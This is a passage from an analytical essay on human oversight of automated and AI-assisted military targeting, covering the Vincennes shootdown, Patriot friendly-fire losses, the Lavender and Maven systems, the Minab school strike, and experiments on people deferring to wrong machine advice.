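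Because the testimony differed so much from the recordings, Fogarty consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects a certain event unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit it. A man convinced that an F-14 was attacking would expect it to dive. This explanation is plausible, but nobody can test it on a single event, and someone who just misread the numbers could have made the same report.

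Expectation helps explain why nobody corrected the mistake. Rogers's adviser on air threats, who sat next to him, could have seen on his own console that the aircraft was climbing, but he passed on the report of a dive without looking. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning colleagues he had found reliable. Rogers rarely read the figures himself, because he thought his operators were better trained to do so.

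Several of the crew later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The airliner did pass through that altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. The mistake also reached the public through Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said in his first statements that the aircraft was diving and was outside its usual corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares those statements with Fogarty's findings.

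This was nearly the reverse of automation bias. The crew trusted one another over the correct data from Aegis, and Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of tactical information. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported the leaked findings in the same way. But the equipment had made both errors easier. The large screens the captain used could not show altitude, and the IFF operator had to adjust the distance by hand. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look at changing both.

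### Whether the right altitude would have stopped him

The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, arguing that an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and that an attacker might well use a civil code and an air corridor as camouflage. Without the F-14 label, the crew would still have treated the aircraft as unidentified and assumed it was hostile.

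Crowe's argument is sound as far as it goes, but it implies that almost nothing except a radio reply or a turn could have cleared the airliner, since a civil code, a steady climb and a position inside an airway could not. On that view, the ship's rules had largely determined the outcome before the aircraft took off. Fogarty gave altitude more weight and called it one of the most useful indicators of peaceful intent.

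The crew of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, had access to similar evidence. Two of its operators thought the aircraft was an airliner, and its captain, who saw it at 11,000 feet, judged that it was no threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gun battle. The Sides therefore shows that a trained crew could reach the right answer, but not that Rogers would have reached it in his position. On the Vincennes, too, one officer jumped up and said that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, and the engagement continued.

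Rogers had obtained a second approval. When the Vincennes reported an approaching F-14 that it meant to shoot down, the regional commander in Bahrain agreed, on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. He had no usable real-time data link and could not check the identification. He relied on the ship's description of the target and so repeated the crew's mistake.

### Warnings that nobody answered

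Rogers and his superiors took the airliner's silence as hostile. American ships broadcast nine warnings, five on a military distress frequency and four on the civil one. Most addressed an "unidentified aircraft" or an "Iranian fighter" at a given course and speed. Fogarty found that a pilot could not easily tell from this wording which aircraft the ship meant. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing* reports that a separate investigation by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, found only one request for identification specifically coded for the airliner. This may have been the warning that the Sides sent in the last minute, which included a transponder code.

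Crowe called it significantly negligent for the airliner not to monitor the distress frequency and answer, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to it because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two sets of controllers. ICAO concluded that the flight crew were properly qualified and showed no sign of being unfit to fly (*Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation*, 1989).

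At about the time Rogers fired, the pilot was making a routine position report to air traffic control. The Vincennes could not hear it because ships in the Gulf had one radio for the civil band, which was tuned to the distress frequency and could take an hour to retune. Listening to the controllers would have provided an out-of-band check that did not depend on the pilot noticing and understanding a warship's warning.

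Answering a challenge could also endanger an airliner. On 8 June a British Airways flight near Dubai acknowledged a challenge from USS Halyburton and turned as instructed, which brought it into a near miss with another civilian aircraft. Of 150 challenges that American ships issued in the month before the shootdown, only two went to commercial aircraft, while 125 went to Iranian military aircraft. Crews would therefore have had little practice in recognising an airliner that failed to answer.

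Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had and that nobody aboard was culpable. Crowe placed the principal responsibility on Iran, which in his view had started the fight and let an airliner fly into it. Fogarty also found that the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the engagement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Navy disciplined no one.

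### Two friendly aircraft taken for missiles

On the Vincennes, the recorded data contradicted the crew, while in the first Patriot loss, the crew accepted the machine's incorrect classification.

Late on 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The British board of inquiry, whose findings are given in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The computer's criteria covered the many missiles of this type worldwide, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

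The battery challenged the Tornado and received no reply. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but its crew had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq were using. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had failed, most likely because it had lost power. Ground staff had checked the transponder before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. The air forces had a procedure for aircraft without working IFF, but it could not help a crew who did not know that theirs had failed. The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, although loading them would not have produced a reply if the whole transponder had lost power.

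The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They believed a missile was coming straight at them, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they operated on their own and could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. It also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

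The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had concentrated on recognising general types of threat instead of identifying false alarms. They followed their rules correctly. In Sterz and colleagues' terms for effective oversight, they had the power to refuse but lacked the information to know that they should.

In April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined this loss and that of the Tornado, and reported that a Patriot had classified one of the aircraft as an attacking ballistic missile. This must have been White's, since the other was the Tornado. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire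 Deaths* adds that the Patriot had mistakenly been tracking the aircraft, so each side had misidentified the other.

According to the Board, encrypted IFF had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. The Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, in which people might be too slow. In one month in Iraq, however, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

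These numbers make silence poor evidence of an enemy. Suppose, for illustration, that IFF fails on 1% of friendly flights. That gives 410 silent friendly flights against nine missiles, so about 98% of the silent objects would be friends. Silence alone would point to an enemy more often than not only if IFF failed on fewer than about one friendly flight in 4,600. The Patriot also required an object to fly like a missile, but a descending Tornado could meet its criteria, so they did not filter out friends well enough.

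The Patriot's error rate depends on whether it is measured against sorties flown or targets fired at. Two friendly aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, which is a tiny share. But the Board's summary describes firings at 11 targets, of which nine were missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so nearly one target in five was friendly. The Board could call the missile defence a substantial success because it counted the intercepted missiles separately from the aircraft.

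### The Gettysburg

A similar misidentification happened on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from USS Harry S. Truman, the aircraft carrier it was accompanying in the Red Sea, though nobody died. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the jet was returning from a strike on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, and that the cruiser mistook it for an incoming missile and fired two missiles. A Business Insider report, reposted by Ubirata Online, says that the Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s and also targeted a third friendly aircraft without firing.

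The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for possible friendly fire. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), commanders saw the danger too late for the call to prevent the shootdown. The investigation described rushed training and equipment failures. The Navy's summary, reproduced by Seawaves, lists among the causes too little training with the rest of the carrier's group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". Forceful backup means that subordinates who doubt a decision say so firmly enough to affect it. An officer on the Vincennes had suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but his captain merely acknowledged the remark.

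The judgement on the Gettysburg's captain seems to have been harsher than the one on Rogers. *Navy Reports Fault Training, Maintenance and Leadership in USS Truman Mishaps*, a Particle.news digest, says that investigators found his decision neither reasonable nor prudent and criticised overreliance on the ship's systems. If that is accurate, the Navy expected a captain to question his systems even when he believed missiles were approaching.

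### More human judgement, or less

The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control over the system's major actions, with new software, displays and training to make that possible. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues almost the opposite in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He says a last-minute human override is least reliable when the stakes are highest, because operators then have the least time and are under the most stress.

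Santoro's example is a white van in a combat zone where intelligence has linked a white van to a threat. Soldiers would judge it by its movements, timing and surroundings. He argues that a designer can build these cues into a model if they are regular enough to guide a soldier, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. Some object that combat is too novel for a model, but he replies that a tired person with seconds to decide is unlikely to handle novelty better. Any system must also trade missed threats against harm to innocent people, and he wants commanders to set that balance in advance. Operators would still watch for signs that the whole system was failing, but not second-guess each engagement.

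The Vincennes incident supports part of this. The crew garbled figures that the computer had recorded correctly. Crowe later suggested a display showing whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling, which would have removed the need to pass the figures on by voice. The case for automating the decision to fire is weaker. Ships had a standing instruction to label every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy, and a computer following it could have treated an approaching airliner that ignored warnings as a target. Rogers had announced that he would fire at 20 miles, but he waited when the airliner reached that point because the ship had detected no radar signals that fitted an attacking fighter. A machine applying his limit would have fired more than a minute earlier.

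In the Tornado case, Santoro could fairly say that the Patriot's designers had failed and that narrower criteria would have helped more than a more sceptical crew. His proposal for monitoring is weaker here, because operators need several errors before they can recognise a pattern of failure. After the Tornado there had been only one error, and the next aircraft was shot down because of a different misclassification.

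Santoro objects to relying on a hurried operator "with no more information than the system itself possesses". The isolated Patriot crew closely fitted that condition, and more authority to refuse would have done little for them. With a working link to headquarters, they might have learned that a friendly aircraft was on its way home. The Board recommended both better links and more operator control, and the links were probably the more useful of the two. Even with better links, however, hesitating would still be dangerous. A minute's delay would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the object had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay could have killed the Patriot crew.

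Training can prepare people for that choice only if it includes targets they should leave alone. After the loss of Iran Air 655, Fogarty recommended that some of the drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, with civil codes, close to simulated enemies. The Navy could also have used these exercises to measure how often its crews wrongly fired. Fifteen years later, the Army still sent Patriot crews to war with training that had not focused on false alarms.

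## Approving AI-recommended targets in Gaza and Iran

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries had to hurry because they believed they were about to be hit, but officers who approve targets from a list are seldom in that position. The time they have for each target depends mainly on how many targets their commanders want, and software can now propose targets much faster than people can examine them. Most of the public evidence about such approvals comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and from the war the United States and Israel started against Iran on 28 February 2026.

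### From data to a strike

A targeting decision-support system is software that gathers intelligence and proposes people or places to attack, but leaves the decision to a person. In outline, the work has four steps:

| Step | What the software does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Combine data | Joins phone records, images, reports and other intelligence about a person or place | Which sources go in, and how old they may be |
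| Score and rank | Compares candidates with known examples and sorts them | What counts as an example, and what score puts a candidate on the list |
| Approve | Presents a candidate for decision | Whether to accept it |
| Assign a weapon | Helps match the target with a weapon and an estimate of civilian deaths | Which weapon to use, and how many deaths to accept |

Confirmation happens in the third step. The approver relies on choices that other people made in the first two steps, and may see only the result, which is a name or location with a score or label. To check that result, the approver needs access to the underlying intelligence and time to examine it.

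Human Rights Watch (2024) analysed how Israel probably scores people. In a presentation in February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists". It used positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers start with people the military already regards as militants and a much larger population whose status is unconfirmed. The algorithm finds characteristics common in the first group and searches for them in the second. In a book, the unit's commander suggested characteristics such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses.

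The training data contain no confirmed civilians, so developers cannot use them to measure how often the tool marks a civilian by mistake. Somebody has to check a sample of its results by hand. The characteristics also become less useful in wartime, when civilians flee their homes and lose or lend their phones. Militants and civilians then look more alike to the software and to anyone who judges by the same characteristics.

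### Six officers' account of Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) is the best-known account of such approvals. It is an investigation for +972 Magazine, which is run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that a program called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspects, most of them junior.

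About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. After that, the officers said, the army in effect asked them to treat Lavender's marks as orders, without requiring them to find out why the program had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence.

The officers said the only remaining check for junior suspects was that the person was male. The military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women in their ranks, so a female target was probably an error. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he handled dozens of targets a day and spent about 20 seconds on each, because telling a male voice from a female one took little time. He said he contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

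General rules also governed the later steps. A tracking program called Where's Daddy? alerted an officer when a marked person came home, and the officer marked the house for bombing. Three of the officers said the air force used only unguided bombs on junior suspects, to save the expensive ones. Two said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect in the first weeks. Several times a bomb hit a house when the suspect was not there, because nobody had checked again.

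On this account, the most important human decision was what score made a person a target. B. said that when targets ran short, officers attacked at a lower threshold because superiors were shouting for more. At times this wider definition of a target brought in police officers and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Including them would have made the program more likely to mark civilians who communicated in similar ways.

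### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces rejected this account. In its response to the Guardian, the military says that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It describes Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of people eligible for attack. It says that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm case by case. It also says that most of its munitions are precision-guided, and denies outright that it has a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

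Part of the statement is compatible with the officers' accounts, because it sets out what the directives require, and what the officers and their colleagues did may have differed. But the two sides contradict each other on whether the military had a predictive tool, and the 2023 presentation supports the officers. In a November 2023 statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the military had also acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

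No public document supports the more specific claims. The count of 37,000, the 90% figure, the male-only check and the civilian limits all come from the unnamed officers. The 20-second figure seems to come from B. alone, who was describing his own practice. Fortune (2024) reported the claims but warned that it could not verify them. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does, but could not document when and where the army used any of these tools. A later NZ Herald report, based on more than a dozen interviews, supports the general claim that automation made it easier to produce large numbers of low-level targets.

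### What the reported figures would imply

If 10% of the 37,000 people marked were marked wrongly, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone means the true number could have been roughly 2,400 to 5,000. The sample also measured accuracy only at the threshold in use at the time. The list was longest when the threshold was low, so the error rate may well have been higher then. Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 people the air force went on to attack.

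The male-only check could stop a mistake only if the wrongly marked person was a woman, because the officer approved every man, militant or civilian. Suppose a fifth of the 3,700 wrongly marked people were women. The check would then have removed 740 of them and left 2,960 men, for a catch rate of 20%. The false refusal rate would have been zero, since no woman on the list could have been a genuine target. According to B., most of Lavender's errors came from operatives who had given a phone to a son, a brother or some other man, so the true catch rate may have been well below 20%.

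At 20 seconds each, 37,000 approvals take about 206 hours, or five working weeks for one person. Sixty a day, a reasonable reading of "dozens", take 20 minutes. Workload alone therefore cannot explain why B. checked so little, and his instructions did not require more. Another officer defended the practice by saying that in war there is no time to investigate every junior suspect. Whether there is time depends partly on how many analysts the army assigns and how soon it wants to bomb. If each check took half an hour (an invented figure), 100 analysts working ten hours a day would finish the list in under 19 days, though a proper investigation might take much longer per suspect.

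*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, attributes such hurried reviews to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. The officers' account points mostly to the pressure. People who obey an order not to examine the evidence are not showing automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it. Teaching the officers to distrust computers would have changed little unless the army also changed the order.

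### Maven and the pace of the Iran war

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), it combines more than 150 kinds of data and lets staff plan and coordinate operations, including the choice of targets. It is used after the first collection of intelligence and before the later stages of human review. Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that before the attack on Iran, Maven had reduced much of that work to several minutes.

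A commentary in War on the Rocks says that Maven was running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and helped to generate and prioritise targets in the war. This is a commentator's claim, not an official finding, and it does not specify what Claude did with any particular target. Anthropic's relations with the government were bad at the time. *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*, from Sen. Mark Kelly's office, says that the administration moved to end federal work with Anthropic after the company objected to removing safeguards against the use of its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance.

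American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. War on the Rocks converts this into about 86 seconds per targeting decision, but that is the average time between strikes, not the time anyone spent looking at a target. Staff drew up the list before the war, and several people can work at once. With 50 reviewers, the same pace would allow each of them 72 minutes per target. B.'s 20 seconds are better evidence, if he reported them correctly, because they measure one person's attention, and nobody can trace a phone's history in that time. A long recorded time would prove less, since the approver could have spent it on something other than checking.

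### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Writing for Reuters, Stewart and Zengerle (2026) cite Iranian officials who say that more than 175 children and teachers died.

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March but has not released its findings, so the known findings come from anonymous officials. According to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school*, the preliminary finding was that officers at US Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, which still listed the school as part of the neighbouring military base.

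In the latest account of the cause, published in the Los Angeles Times on 21 September, officials directly involved in the investigation said that the strike resulted from an accumulation of smaller failures: old intelligence, a compressed schedule, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on the AI in Maven. According to them, the site was already misclassified in the data when it entered Maven, went through the system with the other candidates, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. They did not say that AI had mistaken a school for a base. A Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software.

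The officials criticised people's expectations of Maven. Some Central Command staff thought it would flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. The absence of a warning would have looked to them like a sign that the record was sound, which is how errors of omission arise. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies, so other doubtful records may also have passed human review.

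Commercial satellite images offered evidence against the classification. They show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and one from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress in May that the case was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base, but the images suggest that the school was next to the base and visibly separate from it. According to a Bloomberg report cited by the Los Angeles Times, one analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. In the terms of Gaube and colleagues, oversight failed at its first step because the cue was not available where the approvers were looking.

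American targets traditionally pass through analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, which is many more checks than one officer with 20 seconds. But if all of them rely on one wrong database entry, they will all make the same mistake. A lawyer asked whether a Revolutionary Guard facility is a lawful target can correctly say yes without anyone checking whether the site is still a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists might have checked, but cuts had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, and planners did not involve the specialists. The officials could not say whether such a review would have caught the error.

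A UN fact-finding mission went further than the Pentagon, concluding in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, that this "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime. Three US senators have asked for inspectors general to examine reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated data in Minab. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish that failure.

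### An approval button as evidence of control

At a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, that an approval button does not show that a person controls the decision. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the argument that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control.

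Politicians often treat the final approval as the safeguard. Vice President J.D. Vance said in May that military personnel must keep the final say on targets, according to Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says*. In Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), Representative Beyer objects to letting a machine decide to kill someone "on its own". B.'s approvals, as he described them, would satisfy both men's wording, because a person had the final say on every target and Lavender did not drop the bombs itself.

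Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight, and an approval button meets at most the first, the power to make a difference. A log showing human approval for each of 1,000 targets looks the same whether the approver studied all of them or none. An investigator can learn more from refusals, but they also need interpretation, because an approver who never refuses may have had a perfect list or may not have been reading it.

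### The military case

Commanders have good reasons to want these systems. The planners of the Iran attack hoped to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a missile launcher missed on the first day may fire on the second. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that the United States had to stay ahead because AI gives an advantage in targeting cycles, among other things (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). The software can also combine many sources, which RUSI accepts could, in theory, help analysts judge a target much more accurately.

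People also kill the wrong targets without such software. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right, but the officers gave only Lavender's error rate, which was 10%, and nobody has published how often grieving or tired officers choose wrong targets on their own. The officers said that before the war the army bombed only a few dozen senior militants in their homes, after a long investigation of each, so there is no earlier list of the same kind to compare with Lavender's.

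The argument from speed is strongest for targets that move. The Minab site did not move and had been in the files for years, so someone could have compared its record with a recent photograph at any time before the war. The demand for a very long list of targets made this check less likely.

Another opinion article in The Cipher Brief questions whether review can work. It argues that the AI saves little time if the human independently repeats its analysis, and that the human adds little otherwise. But checking a result is often much easier than producing it. Review is pointless only if the reviewer has no information beyond what the AI already used. In Minab's case, a reviewer would have had to look at just one new image, not reconstruct Iran's order of battle.

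A War on the Rocks article proposes giving some of this checking to an AI red team, a second system that challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds before a commander sees it. The article concedes that a system that sorts the options can hide some of them, and that questioning its reasoning may use up the time saved. A red team using the same outdated database would also fail to identify the school.

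### Watching the system instead of each target

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro proposes an alternative to last-minute overrides in which humans would no longer approve each target. Commanders would choose how to balance missed threats against civilian harm, and designers would build that balance into the system. Operators would watch for patterns of engagement that drift from what commanders expected, or for strange outputs that suggest a fault.

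This would change who is held responsible for a mistake. A commander who bombs a school can face consequences, while a decision built into software is the work of many people. Santoro replies that military law already distinguishes mistakes from negligence and intent, and that the same distinctions can apply to engineers and procurement officers. An engineer who ignored a known fault would bear more blame than one who followed sound procedures. The proposal would at least direct attention to people who now tend to avoid blame because someone else signed the approval.

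Monitoring catches common errors more reliably than rare ones. Suppose monitors draw targets at random and investigate each one thoroughly. If 10% are wrong, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one error. If only one target on a list of 1,000 is wrong, the same sample has a 3% chance of including it, and monitors would have to investigate 950 targets to have a 95% chance of finding it. Monitoring can therefore expose a scoring system that often confuses police officers with militants, but it will usually miss one school on a long list. Catching the school requires a check on every target, though a simple one might be enough, such as a rule that nobody may approve a building without a recent image. Software could enforce the rule, which would fit Santoro's preference for decisions made at the design stage.

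Lavender, as the officers describe it, is uncomfortably close to Santoro's model. The army checked a sample, found a 10% error rate, accepted it, and stopped examining individuals. Those in charge also lowered the threshold when they wanted more targets. His scheme would have to prevent this, because a balance that commanders set in advance means little if officers can change it when targets run short.

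### Records that would reveal a catch rate

An investigation into a notorious strike looks at one approval that should have been a refusal. A catch rate also requires the other wrong targets, including those that someone stopped. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, propose questions that legislators should put to the Pentagon about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. To measure the approvers, outsiders would need answers to some very dull ones, from records such as these:

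- every target the system proposed, including those that people refused, with its score and the threshold in force;
- what the approver could see, what they opened, and the date of each piece of intelligence;
- the decision, the time spent on it, and the reason for any refusal;
- a later verdict on a random sample of approvals and refusals, from people who took no part in them.

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and officers refuse 80. Independent reviewers find that 50 of the refusals were right and 30 were mistaken. They also check a sample of 92 of the 920 approved targets and find two that officers should have refused, which suggests about 20 among all 920. The officers therefore stopped about 71% of the wrong targets (50 of about 70) and refused about 3% of the sound ones (30 of about 930). But two errors are too few for a precise estimate. At the usual 95% confidence level, the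 share of wrong targets stopped could be anywhere from about 42% to 95%, and the reviewers would need a much larger sample to narrow that range.

The later verdict on each target is the hardest record to obtain. Reviewers can establish whether a building was a school, but after an airstrike they may be unable to tell whether a dead man was a junior militant or someone who had borrowed a militant's phone. In exercises, an army could plant false targets in the list, some with old photographs and some with phones that have changed hands, and count how many its officers refuse. Inspectors with security clearance could examine the secret records and publish only the rates, which would give an enemy very little information about where the next strike will fall.

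## Experiments with wrong and persuasive machine advice

Outsiders do not know how many wrong targets military officers refuse. Experimenters can measure how many wrong recommendations volunteers reject, because they decide in advance when the machine will be wrong. In the experiments on wrong advice described here, volunteers made a judgement, received a machine's advice and could then change their answer. They often gave up correct answers. Other experiments tested persuasive machine advice, which is closer to what an approver faces when an impostor writes the request.

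### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), people played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said which symbol had been on it and how confident they were, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

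The robot's advice was uninformative because it agreed with the participant in half of the rounds and disagreed in the other half, regardless of who was right. Participants did not know this, although the robot had introduced itself as fallible and told them that the final decision was theirs. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The instructions said that enemies left alive would kill civilians, so never firing was not a safe choice. Participants did not learn during the task whether any answer was right.

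The first experiment used 135 undergraduates and the second 423 American volunteers recruited online.

| | Undergraduates | Online volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first answer in deciding whether to fire, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
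| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the rounds where the robot disagreed, the online volunteers' final answers were right 41.3% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. If their initial answers in those rounds were right 65% of the time, the robot was right only 35% of the time, so their result was close to what they would have scored by always giving way. Over all 12 rounds, the drop in accuracy was about half as large, because the robot's agreement changed almost nothing. Overall accuracy would have fallen from about 72% to 63% among the students and from 65% to 53% among the volunteers.

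In both experiments, participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to give way to it. The average rating was about 4 out of 5. Students who gave way had also been less confident in their first answer, rating their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who held firm. In both experiments, people were less willing to abandon a judgement that a building held civilians than one that it held enemies, so the robot was somewhat less likely to talk them into a strike than out of one.

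The robot's appearance made little difference. Students deferred to a life-sized robot in the room about as often as to its image on a screen. In the online experiment, people changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid, 68.9% with a talking machine with cameras, and 65.1% when that same machine showed its verdict in a text box. A plain line of text on an approval screen might therefore influence people nearly as much as a humanoid robot.

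### Whether giving way was unreasonable

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and given what the robot was worth, it was. Whether the participants reasoned badly is less clear. Suppose a person is right with probability p and an adviser, whose errors are independent, with probability q. When they disagree, the chance that the person is right is

p(1 − q) ÷ [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

When a student with p = 72% disagrees with a random adviser, the student still has a 72% chance of being right and should hold firm. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, that chance drops to about 22%, and the student should give way. A person should yield whenever q is greater than p. The online volunteers did believe the robot was better at the task than they were, and afterwards rated its ability 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85.

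They had no good reason to believe this, but they had little chance of finding out that it was false. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred that the robot was faulty because it disagreed half the time. Few people could have inferred this, even if they kept count, because the robot disagreed six times in 12 rounds, and a robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with the average student about four times.

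The participants also could not check the robot's advice, because the symbol was gone and their only evidence against the robot was their memory of a picture they had seen for less than a second. Much of this behaviour may therefore not be automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, since their definition requires usable contrary evidence. The experiment is better evidence that people who are unsure will assume an unfamiliar machine is competent, and will act on that assumption even when they believe lives are at stake in the real decisions the task imitates.

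That assumption seems to depend on the kind of question. People expect machines to be good at recognising a symbol in a photograph. But in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers on ethical military decisions, participants often doubted whether the robot understood morality at all. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." However, the participants were describing their own reasoning. Some who agreed with the robot gave their own reasons for doing so, but its advice may have influenced them without their crediting it.

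### Nine countries and a military academy

Students and online volunteers differ from trained operators in ways that could shift the results in either direction. Operators have practice, know the equipment and may have seen it fail, but they may also have learned that it nearly always works, and they have a commander waiting for a decision. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures and that others should repeat the work with soldiers, police and emergency medical staff.

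Another experiment tested both the public and future officers. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft with partly hidden features was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which was right or wrong at random. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested.

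Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased, as measured by an index of their knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of changing an answer after the AI's suggestion was 20% for people with the least background, 25% at the peak and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this view, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some exposure trust it too much, and only the most knowledgeable have a sense of when it fails.

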